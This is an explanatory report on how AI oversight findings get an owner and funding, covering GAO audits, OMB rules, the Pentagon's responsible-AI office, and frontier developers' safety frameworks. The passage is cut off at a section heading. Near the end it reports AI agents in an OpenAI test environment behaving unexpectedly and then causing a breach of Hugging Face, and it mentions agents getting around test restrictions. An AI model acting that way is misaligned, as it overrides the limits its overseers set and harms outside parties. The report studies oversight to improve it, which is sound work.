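# Who owns and pays for the fix when AI oversight findings exceed the finder's budget

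## Why the people who find AI problems rarely control the money to fix them

AI oversight is the work of checking whether AI systems, and the organisations that build or run them, meet stated standards. Government auditors do this work, as do the White House offices that write rules for federal agencies, the safety teams inside AI companies, and the independent testing organisations that companies allow to examine their models. They mostly produce documents. Fixing the problems they report takes engineers, contract money or computing power ("compute"), which AI developers ration much as they do cash. The person who reports a problem usually cannot commit any of these.

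The split between finding AI problems and controlling the money to fix them exists both in the US government and inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Organisations create part of this split on purpose, for good reasons. But it can leave a problem uncorrected for years after everyone involved has agreed that it is real.

### The basic terms

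The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but it published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the SBA had not consistently followed the reporting rules. GAO recommended that the agency's chief information officer establish policies for meeting the rules and document how staff carry them out. The SBA agreed with the recommendation.

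The yearly inventory is a requirement, an action the recipient must take under a law, an order or a binding internal policy. GAO's conclusion is a finding, a documented statement that an AI system or its management falls short of a stated standard. GAO's advice is a recommendation, an action proposed in response to a finding, and the SBA could have declined it. Remediation is the work that removes the shortfall. Here that means writing the policies and then publishing complete inventories every year, which costs little beyond staff time, but many AI findings are far more expensive to remedy.

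An official can more easily decline to pay for a fix when a project falls short of a memo than when it falls short of a statute, though it can be hard to tell from outside whether a document is guidance or a requirement. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of systems in use. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how the department applies the tenets, says the document is a memo, "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that staff should implement it. Of ten officials who answered GAO's survey about their AI projects, four said the specifications for those projects did not align with the tenets.

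The owner of a finding is the named person who must answer for whether it is fixed. The budget holder is the person who can commit the money, staff or compute that the fix needs. Suppose an auditor finds that a benefits agency never tested its claim-screening model on applicants over seventy. The agency names the manager of the claims programme as owner. A proper test needs an outside contractor and $300,000. The manager has neither the money nor the power to reallocate it, but the agency's chief financial officer has both. The manager must therefore answer for a fix that depends on the chief financial officer, whom the finding may not name.

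The financial officer has budget authority, which the manager lacks. In the US government this is the legal power to commit public money, and in a company it is the power to assign money, staff or compute. A requirement without the money to carry it out is called an unfunded requirement.

### Three ways of separating finding from funding

In the most familiar arrangement, an outside reviewer finds the problem. GAO can recommend changes to the programmes it audits, but it cannot order them and has no say over the programmes' budgets. An inspector general, the independent auditor and investigator inside a federal agency, is closer to the programmes but does not run their budgets either. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is an outside assessor, an independent organisation given access to a company's models or systems to evaluate them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*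 (Schuett, 2023) gives the example of METR, a research organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude models. METR does not regard itself as an auditor, though Schuett counts it as one for his purposes. Such an assessor can report that a model did something dangerous in a test, but it has no engineers inside the company to assign to the problem.

In a second pattern, a central office sets rules for programmes it does not fund. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, did this for civilian AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum tells agencies to put minimum safeguards on AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that do not comply. It also tells them to "allocate appropriate resources"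 to the changes, so the agencies have to find those resources themselves. OMB prepares the president's budget proposal, but only Congress can appropriate the money.

The same division exists one level down. OMB requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer, whose jobs include coordinating the agency's use of AI and managing its risks. This officer gives "guidance on AI investments" to the agency head and the chief financial officer and supports efforts to track AI spending, but other people decide what to spend.

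OMB's memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report on the review Czyz directed, describes how the department divided the work in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The CDAO provides guidance and policy. The military services, defence agencies and other components carry out the tasks the plan assigns them, and must identify the resources and people to do so.

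Within a developer, the separation follows from how companies organise risk management. Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, which is common among listed companies, especially in finance. The first line builds and sells the product and bears ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first; a safety or compliance team would normally belong to this line. The third line, internal audit, evaluates whether risk management works, stays out of core operations, and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. The roles of adviser, challenger and auditor do not include the power to allocate compute or staff. A safety team may have its own researchers and some compute for experiments, but to get a product model retrained or its release delayed, it has to persuade whoever runs the product.

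### Why the separation is partly deliberate

The best reason for keeping findings and budgets apart is that a reviewer who manages or pays for a fix ends up judging their own work. Auditors call this the "self-review threat". It is one of the threats to independence listed in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, the rulebook for auditors of federal, state and local programmes. Auditors who have done non-audit work for an organisation may fail to evaluate that work properly when a new audit depends on it.

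In the benefits example, suppose the auditor had a repair fund, spent $300,000 of it on the test and picked the contractor. If someone asked a year later whether the test was any good, the auditor would be evaluating its own choice of contractor, and a harsh evaluation would embarrass the auditor as much as the agency. A repair fund could also bias the findings, since an auditor with $300,000 to spend has some reason to notice problems that cost that much to fix.

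The rules on personal interest follow similar reasoning. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor who should not audit a federal loan programme because they are enrolled in it. GAO also asks its own analysts to attest biweekly to their independence. Independence from senior management is central to Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers, and he names capture by senior management as one of internal audit's main weaknesses.

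Independence can make audits less effective. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) draws on the history of financial and safety audits and notes that auditing presupposes that auditor and auditee operate independently, yet works best when the two collaborate towards a common goal. Auditors also depend on the people they audit for access to evidence. Mökander adds that no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it, and that AI auditing did not yet have institutions as rigorous as those behind workplace safety.

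The self-review argument is strong, but it covers only some of the cases above. It justifies keeping GAO, an inspector general or an internal audit team away from the repair budget, though an auditor could still estimate what a repair would cost. It does not explain why a central office should write rules and leave others to pay for them, since OMB and the CDAO are managers, and managers routinely control budgets. The more likely reasons for that arrangement are that the components know their own systems and already hold the budgets. Those reasons hold only if the components have money or people to spare.

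### What the separation costs

When one group finds a problem and another controls the money to fix it, each can truthfully say that the next step belongs to someone else. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* describes a clear example from GAO's review of 44 federal AI contracts and agreements awarded between 2018 and 2025. OMB had said that agencies should share what they learn from buying AI, using an online repository developed by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Officials at four agencies, including GSA itself, told GAO that they were not prepared to do this because their own agencies' policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

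OMB had issued its guidance, GSA had developed the repository, and the purchasing officials were following their agencies' policies, so nobody in that account was being evasive. GAO addressed recommendations to the heads of agencies, who can change those policies. For instance, it asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to ensure that the Under Secretary for Management rewrites the department's policies. GAO lists that recommendation as open.

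*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026. By February 2026, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council where Pentagon components could discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said they had faced difficulties in those months that closer collaboration could have eased. GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, but CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised under a different part of the Pentagon.

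The department had agreed to deal with the vacancies GAO reported, but the posts were likely to stay empty. Officials gave restructuring as the reason, and GAO's figures do not show that a shortage of money caused either the vacancies or the 29 unfinished efforts. They do show that a department can authorise a post, and even formally agree to deal with its vacancy, without anyone doing the work. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, had told a 2025 hearing that the department does not lack senior people but often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

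Something similar happened with an older recommendation to the Pentagon, in which GAO asked the department to make the CDAO assign responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed at first, then agreed fully in a corrective action plan sent in August 2024, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on such matters.

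### Different kinds of scarcity

A federal agency may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and only for the purposes Congress named. If a finding arrives after the year's money has been committed, the owner may have no lawful way to pay for the fix before the next budget, even with a sound case and a willing chief financial officer. Staff are scarce too. GAO reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which increased its number of AI uses between 2023 and 2024, has had difficulty complying with federal AI policy, finding enough technical resources and budget, and hiring an AI workforce.

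A developer's executives can move engineers or chips to a safety problem overnight, without waiting for a legislature. But for as long as the fix takes, it competes with training the next model and finishing releases that bring in revenue. An agency official who refuses a fix can sometimes show that no money is legally available, but when a developer refuses, someone has nearly always judged that something else matters more, even if nobody recorded that judgement.

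### The scale of the demand

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 94 AI requirements that were current as of July 2025 and applied, or had implications, across the US government. GAO's staff found them by reviewing five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Fifteen of the requirements fall on OMB itself and nine on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Others apply to agencies generally, such as the yearly inventory that the SBA published late and the duty to have a Chief AI Officer.

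The count of 94 leaves out requirements that concern only one agency, so a given department may have more to do than the list suggests. But GAO counted some closely related duties separately. Three of OMB's fifteen, for example, concern a single AI training programme. The total can also change quickly. A 2023 executive order from President Biden contained over 100 AI requirements, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. GAO recorded the source, the responsible party and any due date for each of the 94, but not what the work would cost or who would pay, so the count does not show how many are unfunded.

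GAO's earlier recommendations give a rough sense of how quickly agencies act. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about carrying out federal AI requirements, and ten of those agencies agreed with theirs. By July 2025 three of the 19 had implemented four recommendations between them. The two completed actions that GAO describes were both paperwork, an inventory of staff rotation programmes and a set of compliance plans. Changes in federal policy probably caused some of the delay, and GAO does not say how much was due to money.

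Getting from a finding to a fix takes several decisions, usually by different people. Someone has to name an owner for the problem, because otherwise nobody will ask for the money to fix it. The owner then has to get the resources from whoever holds the budget. Until the resources arrive, an authorised person must decide whether the system keeps running and under what limits. If the system is dangerous, that decision cannot wait for a budget and may have to be made on the first day. If the budget holder refuses or does not reply, the owner or the reviewer escalates to someone with the power to force a choice. Finally, someone must decide when to close the finding because it needs no further action, either because the fix worked or for another stated reason.

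## Naming the person who must answer for a finding

The choice of owner determines who has to ask for the money to fix a finding and who gets the reminder a year later. Federal agencies followed a written procedure for answering audits long before they bought any AI. AI developers have published much more about who decides whether to release a model than about who must repair one.

### How a federal agency answers an audit

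The government procedure comes mainly from the 1982 revision of OMB Circular A-50, *Audit Followup*, which covers reports by inspectors general, GAO and other auditors. Each agency head must designate a top manager as the audit follow-up official. This official must personally ensure that managers answer audit reports on time, that someone settles disagreements, and that the managers themselves make the corrections they have promised.

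Auditors normally send a draft to the programme's managers, consider their comments and then issue a final report. The managers must reply in writing. If they agree with a finding, they set out what they will do and, where appropriate, by when. If they disagree, they must explain why in full and, if the dispute is about what the law allows, give the legal basis. A more senior manager or the follow-up official then settles the disagreement. Agencies must reach this point, which the circular calls "resolution", within six months of the final report, but they can do so without having changed anything.

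The Inspector General Act defines a "management decision" as management's evaluation of an audit report's findings and its final decision on how to respond. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 gives agencies six months to make that decision and twelve months from the date of the report to finish the work. Inspectors general tell Congress twice a year which reports still lack a decision. When GAO makes a recommendation, the agency head has 180 days to tell GAO and several congressional committees in writing what the agency has done or plans to do.

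Take the benefits agency that never tested its claim-screening model on applicants over seventy. Suppose its inspector general issues the report on 1 March. The agency then has until 1 September to make its management decision and until the following March to finish the fix. In August the manager of the claims programme agrees with the finding and promises a test by December. The decision is on time and contains a name, an action and a date. But the chief financial officer, who controls the $300,000 the test would cost, has signed nothing, so in December the manager can truthfully report that the money never came.

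Circular A-50 puts some pressure on individuals by requiring agencies to make sure that the performance appraisals of "appropriate officials" reflect how well those officials resolve and implement audit recommendations. In the example, that pressure falls only on the claims manager unless the agency also treats the chief financial officer as an appropriate official.

In a better decision, the manager would commit to running the test, and the chief financial officer would either commit to supplying the $300,000 by a stated date or refuse in writing. If the officer refused, the follow-up official would have a disagreement to settle while the six-month period was still running. This requires one more signature and creates some awkwardness within the agency.

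The circular applies only to audits, so none of these deadlines applies when an agency's own AI office finds a shortfall, or when a contractor finds one in a test before launch. The agency then has to set its own deadline and decide who must reply, and it could reasonably copy the form of the management decision.

### Manager, executive or central office

The candidates for owner are usually the manager who runs the system, a senior executive above that manager, and the central AI or safety office.

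The system manager knows how the model works, which contractor maintains it and what changing it would break. The manager can also start work the same week. But an expensive fix will exceed the manager's budget, and he or she has an interest in keeping the system running because the programme's targets probably depend on it.

A senior executive can move money between programmes or postpone a launch, so fewer fixes depend on someone else's permission. But an executive who owns sixty findings will know little about most of them and will delegate them informally, so the register will list someone who is not doing the work.

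The central office is the most likely to notice that four programmes have the same shortfall, and it can set one standard for all of them. But it rarely employs the engineers or holds the contracts. If it takes charge of a repair, it also has to judge its own work, the same self-review problem that keeps auditors from holding repair budgets.

A sensible rule is to name the lowest-ranking person who can direct the work and commit the money for it. For a missing document, that is the system manager. For the $300,000 test, it is an executive with authority over the claims programme and its budget, and the system manager does the work on that executive's behalf. The central office keeps the list and challenges weak answers. It should own a finding only when the shortfall is in its own work. For example, when the Small Business Administration's AI inventory was late, GAO directed its recommendation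 to the chief information officer.

### The Chief AI Officer

In a federal agency, the obvious central candidate is the Chief AI Officer. In a 2024 memorandum, OMB told agencies to appoint these officers, and it kept the role when it replaced the memorandum in 2025. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues searched public sources, as they stood in October 2024, to find out who held the post at 266 agencies. Eighty agencies had disclosed an officer on an official government website, including 33 of the 35 large agencies. Some of the other 186 may have had officers they had not disclosed there.

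Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another significant post. Chief information officers made up 29 percent of the named officials and chief data officers 15 percent. Only one agency brought in someone from outside government. Forty-five of the 80 had identifiable experience in technology outside government, but fewer than half of them had worked in fields focused on AI.

Wang and colleagues accept that having one official hold two posts may be practical, given the shortages of time and resources that agencies report. A stronger argument, where findings are concerned, is that a chief information officer already has staff, contracts and a say in the technology budget, and can sometimes fix a problem without asking anyone. An officer with no other post would have to borrow all of this, since the agencies that requested money for the office, excluding the Pentagon, asked for only $270,000 on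 average.

Wang and colleagues question whether people with demanding principal jobs can give AI governance enough attention. Holding two posts also creates a conflict of interest. A chief information officer who bought a system may later have to decide, as Chief AI Officer, whether its safeguards are good enough. That officer's other post provides the means to fix a problem, but also a motive for thinking it isn't serious. Where the Chief AI Officer bought or runs the system, someone else should decide whether the agency's answer to the finding is adequate.

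Large agencies could do this through their AI governance boards. The 2024 rules required the 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act to convene a board of senior officials. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 37 mentioned some kind of internal governance body. A board that includes the budget office can bring together the owner and the budget holder, which the management decision does not. However, 28 of the 42 plans already named barriers to responsible use of AI, and a shortage of resources was among the most common.

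### Who recommends and who decides at AI developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 divides decisions about a model's safety among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group uses two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, to assess how much risk would remain.

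The Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position as GAO. It can say that a model needs another month of work, but only management can grant that time. The board committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, will join. Such a committee can question a refusal by management, but it is too far from the engineering to be responsible for a repair.

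The division of roles may be changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board committee. A finding is more likely to lead to a decision if such a review is compulsory.

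OpenAI has been more specific about which of its companies answers to which regulator. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU code, to "draft and implement a remediation plan". The legal function runs the process for updating the framework, but OpenAI names no post that must carry out the remediation plan, so a company could be liable for a shortfall that no individual inside it has the job of fixing.

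Anthropic has given one person more of this responsibility. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions, received reports of possible non-compliance and had to notify the board promptly of serious cases. The officer also oversaw the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Few published job descriptions in this field link responsibility for safety so directly to paying for it, although overseeing an allocation gives the officer less power than making one.

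The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and they shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Companies, like governments, sometimes give one person two posts. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He had the standing to get a problem fixed, but he also had a large stake in the research that a fix might slow down.

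The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on committees. When a model reached an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company was to draw up a response plan and take it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council can bring together more kinds of expertise than one officer has, but the framework left the choice of council open. Someone with an overdue finding needs to know which council is responsible and which of its members will pursue the matter.

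All three arrangements concern decisions about a model as a whole, such as whether it is safe to release. A narrower finding, such as an outside assessor's discovery that one monitoring tool misses a type of attack, may never reach these bodies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the terms include access to unfinished models, source code and the engineers responsible for the work. The "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish them. Researchers are well placed to understand such a finding, but they will need an executive's help if the fix requires retraining a model.

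### The reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI changed who would hear about such problems in July 2026 by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

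The company gave coordination problems as its reason. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them on shorter cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo from a report in Wired, along with Chen's statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

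An executive who runs both research and safety can assign a researcher to a fix without a negotiation between departments. This helps the owner of a finding because it narrows the gap between owner and budget holder, perhaps to nothing. But it also means that the same person weighs the fix against the research schedule. When two executives disagree about a delay, the chief executive or the board may hear about it, whereas one executive deciding alone produces no dispute for anyone to notice.

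In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the company's reported explanation that it was streamlining. OpenAI disputes the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its account.

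As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that OpenAI has assigned areas such as biological risk and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. She objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. The new arrangement may be an improvement for findings within one subject, such as a problem with biological safeguards, because they have an obvious owner. But there is no obvious owner for a problem that involves a model's hacking ability, the security of the test environment and the model's own tendencies. Of the people identified in the spokesperson's statement, Jain is the lowest-ranking to whom all the subject leaders report, and even she would need help from the security staff.

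Critics make the broader complaint that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The reorganisation is weak evidence for this allegation, because a company that wanted safety staff to have more influence over research could have reorganised in the same way. How often Glaese delays research for a safety fix would be much better evidence.

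### Commitment 8 of the EU code

Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to define responsibilities for managing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, at all levels of the organisation. They also promise to give the people who hold those responsibilities appropriate resources and to promote a healthy risk culture.

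The code separates four kinds of responsibility.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would typically hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
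| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners with risk management and checking on it | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Giving the board or an equivalent body evidence on whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function and outside assurance as appropriate |

The code presumes that the arrangement in the last column is sufficient. A signatory can allocate the responsibilities differently if it can show that its own structure is also sufficient, and the code makes allowances for smaller companies.

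Executives who own a risk are also supposed to assign parts of it to operational managers, such as those in charge of a particular product. A finding about that product would then almost automatically have an owner, with a named executive above them. The code assigns ownership to the people who create the risk, who also have the engineers and compute, and assigns monitoring to an executive who has no research schedule or product launch to protect.

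Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could plausibly own systemic risk in the code's sense. Under the code's presumption, however, she could not also be the executive who monitors that risk, because she runs research. OpenAI could meet the presumption by giving the monitoring to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer or chief information security officer.

The code is unusually specific about resources. A signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of these responsibilities, in proportion to the risks. Resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power. OMB's instruction that agencies "allocate appropriate resources" leaves each agency to work out who should get what. Under Commitment 8, a safety manager who has a finding but no compute to fix it can argue that the company is breaking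 its own undertaking. But the code sets no minimum, so the manager and the company could still disagree about how much is appropriate.

Under the commitment on culture, signatories are also expected to let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, to maintain internal channels for reporting concerns and not to retaliate against people who use them. Without measures like these, a finding may never get an owner.

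### Two designs for AI companies

The code leaves companies to decide how assurance would work in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits and the board approves it. The auditors report to the board, have access to senior management and may examine three levels of the company: the behaviour of its models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), and its governance, including release decisions and the ways of overriding them.

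The level of a finding is a good guide to who should own it. A model-level finding can hold up a release, and dealing with it takes scarce safety specialists and repeated testing, so its owner must be senior enough to delay a launch. A system-level finding usually belongs to whoever runs security or infrastructure, and Gomez and colleagues expect audits there to cause less disruption because most of that work is off the main path to a release. Governance-level findings are cheap to investigate but can be the hardest to assign, because the natural owner may be the executive whose conduct the auditors criticised.

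The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards already require an audit's final report to name the people responsible for addressing the findings and the date by which they plan to finish. Suppose an audit shows that three of a developer's last ten releases went ahead before anyone had signed the safety review. A usable entry would give the rule that staff broke, the evidence, the likely cause and the consequence. It would then name the head of product as the owner of the repair, which is to make the release system block any release without a signature, and set a deadline of 30 days. It should also name the engineering director who will lend two people for the work. The standards do not require this last detail, but the repair may well depend on it.

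Deadlines also need thought. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers make a major release roughly every 110 days. If a company adopted the federal government's six-month deadline for management decisions, it could release a new model before deciding whether to accept a finding about the old one.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a design in which the seriousness of a finding determines who owns it. They worry about AI systems writing so much of a developer's code that no employee understands it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. Those people may not use AI to produce their answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person has to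 show that they understood it when they approved it.

The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers a gap in something non-critical, and the manager responsible for the work owns the fix, which has a deadline. After a failure, an executive leader of the organisation responsible for the work owns the fix, and the company must pause releases of any system that depends on that work, including internal releases, until the gap is fixed. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back what it has released.

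The contributors see a draft and can ask for corrections. The final report goes to them, their managers, the company's leadership and whoever else is responsible for governance. The contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force while they wait, so they have little reason to appeal just to gain time.

The findings would be few enough for executives to read. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25 percent of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits each quarter would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. At that rate, executives would receive about four findings a quarter between them. The executive who must answer for a finding would also have a strong reason to find money for the repair, because under the proposal that executive's own releases wait until it is complete. The same executive probably controls the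 staff who could do the work.

No developer has reported trying such audits. Engineering and research leaders would enforce the restrictions, with auditors monitoring them, so the executives under the most pressure to ship would be policing their own releases. A conditional pass also still leaves the manager responsible for a fix that may need someone else's staff.

The proposal does settle who owns a fault in work that an AI system did, a question older procedures never had to consider. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it the AI performed. This rule is easy to write down, but an owner who never understood the work will have trouble repairing it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who said that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by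 models.

### How ownership fails

GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility for defining its AI workforce. The recommendation is still open, and is likely to stay open because nobody owns the task, which is the problem GAO found. The surest protection is to refuse to issue a finding until it names the person responsible for it, with the head of the organisation as the default. Most heads will soon name someone else to avoid remaining the owner themselves.

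A finding can have two owners for good reasons, as OpenAI's division of legal responsibility shows. If an assessor finds a fault in the safeguards of a model that OpenAI sells in both the US and the EU, the American company answers for it under California's law and the Irish company under the EU's code. Both probably depend on the same engineers. The two companies can share the legal duty, but the repair needs a single owner, so someone inside OpenAI must decide which company will instruct those engineers. Otherwise, each may reasonably assume that the other has done so.

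Naming the Pentagon's understaffed Responsible AI Division as the owner of another finding would have completed the register but done little to get the finding fixed. An owner who lacks the resources for a fix should be able to reject the assignment in writing within a few days, stating what is missing and who has it. The rejection then goes to the budget holder as a request. Without this right, the shortage comes to light only after the deadline has passed, and it looks like the owner's fault.

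People often leave, and offices often move, before a finding is resolved, as with the Pentagon's central AI office. At OpenAI, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 gives both the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness the right to propose changes to it. By the end of July the head of safety systems was an interim appointee. If the Financial Times's August report is right, which OpenAI denies, the preparedness team was also gone by then. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues give the people who keep building on that work about two months to show that they understand it. Findings need a shorter limit. Until a successor accepts a finding in writing, the departing owner's superior should own it.

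Early warnings may not reach the leaders who need them. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI noticed unexpected behaviour by AI agents in a test environment. In July, agents in that environment caused the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the agents' unexpected communication with one another in May among the relevant events before the breach. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". According to Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the May observation or did not know what it meant.

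The public facts do not establish that the team decided to keep quiet. The team may have thought the behaviour was just a curiosity, or told a manager who thought so. The organisational failure is the same in either case, because one part of the company had information that another part needed six weeks later.

On paper, OpenAI had a route for such warnings. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a safety incident plan that includes employee escalation as a way of detecting incidents, with procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams. But such a procedure starts when an employee recognises a possible incident, and in May the significance of what the team had seen may not have been obvious. Asking staff to escalate serious problems leaves the hardest judgement, whether a problem is serious, to the people with the least context. It is safer to list events that staff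 must report regardless of how serious they seem, such as an agent getting around a restriction in a test, and to name a person who receives the reports and owns each one until someone else accepts it. OpenAI's plan after the breach includes centralising its incident response, which would at least give teams one place to send odd observations.

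## Finding the money inside a government agency

Once a finding has an owner, a US federal agency can try to fund the fix in four ways. It can absorb the cost in the programme's existing budget, move money from another purpose, apply to a fund that agencies share, or ask Congress for money in the next budget. It makes sense to try them in that order, because each involves more people than the one before and usually takes longer.

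An invented example shows roughly how much longer. Suppose the benefits agency finally tests its claim-screening model on applicants over seventy and finds that it wrongly flags many of them as likely frauds. The Chief AI Officer's office, which has a budget of $270,000 a year, reports this on 1 December 2026, two months into a fiscal year that runs from October to September. The fix will cost $1.8 million: $200,000 for better test data, $400,000 for staff to recheck the flagged claims, and $1.2 million for a contractor to rebuild the model. The executive in charge of the claims programme owns the finding.

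### Why an agency cannot simply overspend

Congress limits a federal agency's money by amount, purpose and time. An agency that exceeded its budget to make an urgent repair would therefore be breaking the law, whereas a company can overspend and explain itself afterwards.

The Antideficiency Act enforces the limit on amount. Officials may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, or sign a contract that commits the government to pay before Congress has provided the money. OMB releases the money in instalments, often one per quarter, and officials may not exceed those either. An agency that breaks these rules must report the violation to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can be suspended without pay or dismissed, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

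So the benefits agency cannot sign a $1.8 million contract in December with $600,000 in hand and hope to find the rest by summer. It could sign a $600,000 contract for a first stage, with an option to buy the second stage if more money arrives.

A separate statute requires agencies to spend money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. If Congress gave an agency $5 million to renovate its offices, the agency can't use any of it to rebuild a model, even if the renovation could wait. Much of an agency's operating money is also limited to a single year. The money must go toward that year's needs, and after 30 September the agency can't make new commitments with what is left. So the agency can't save leftover operating money for AI repairs unless Congress has given it a fund for that purpose.

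The rules protect Congress's control of public money, but they also give a reluctant official an excuse. When a finance officer says that no money is available, the owner should ask which accounts the officer checked, how much uncommitted money each one has, and whether a lawyer has reviewed what each may pay for. Sometimes the money is legally available and the officer would rather spend it on something else. That may be reasonable, but someone should have to defend it as a choice rather than a legal constraint.

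### Absorbing the cost

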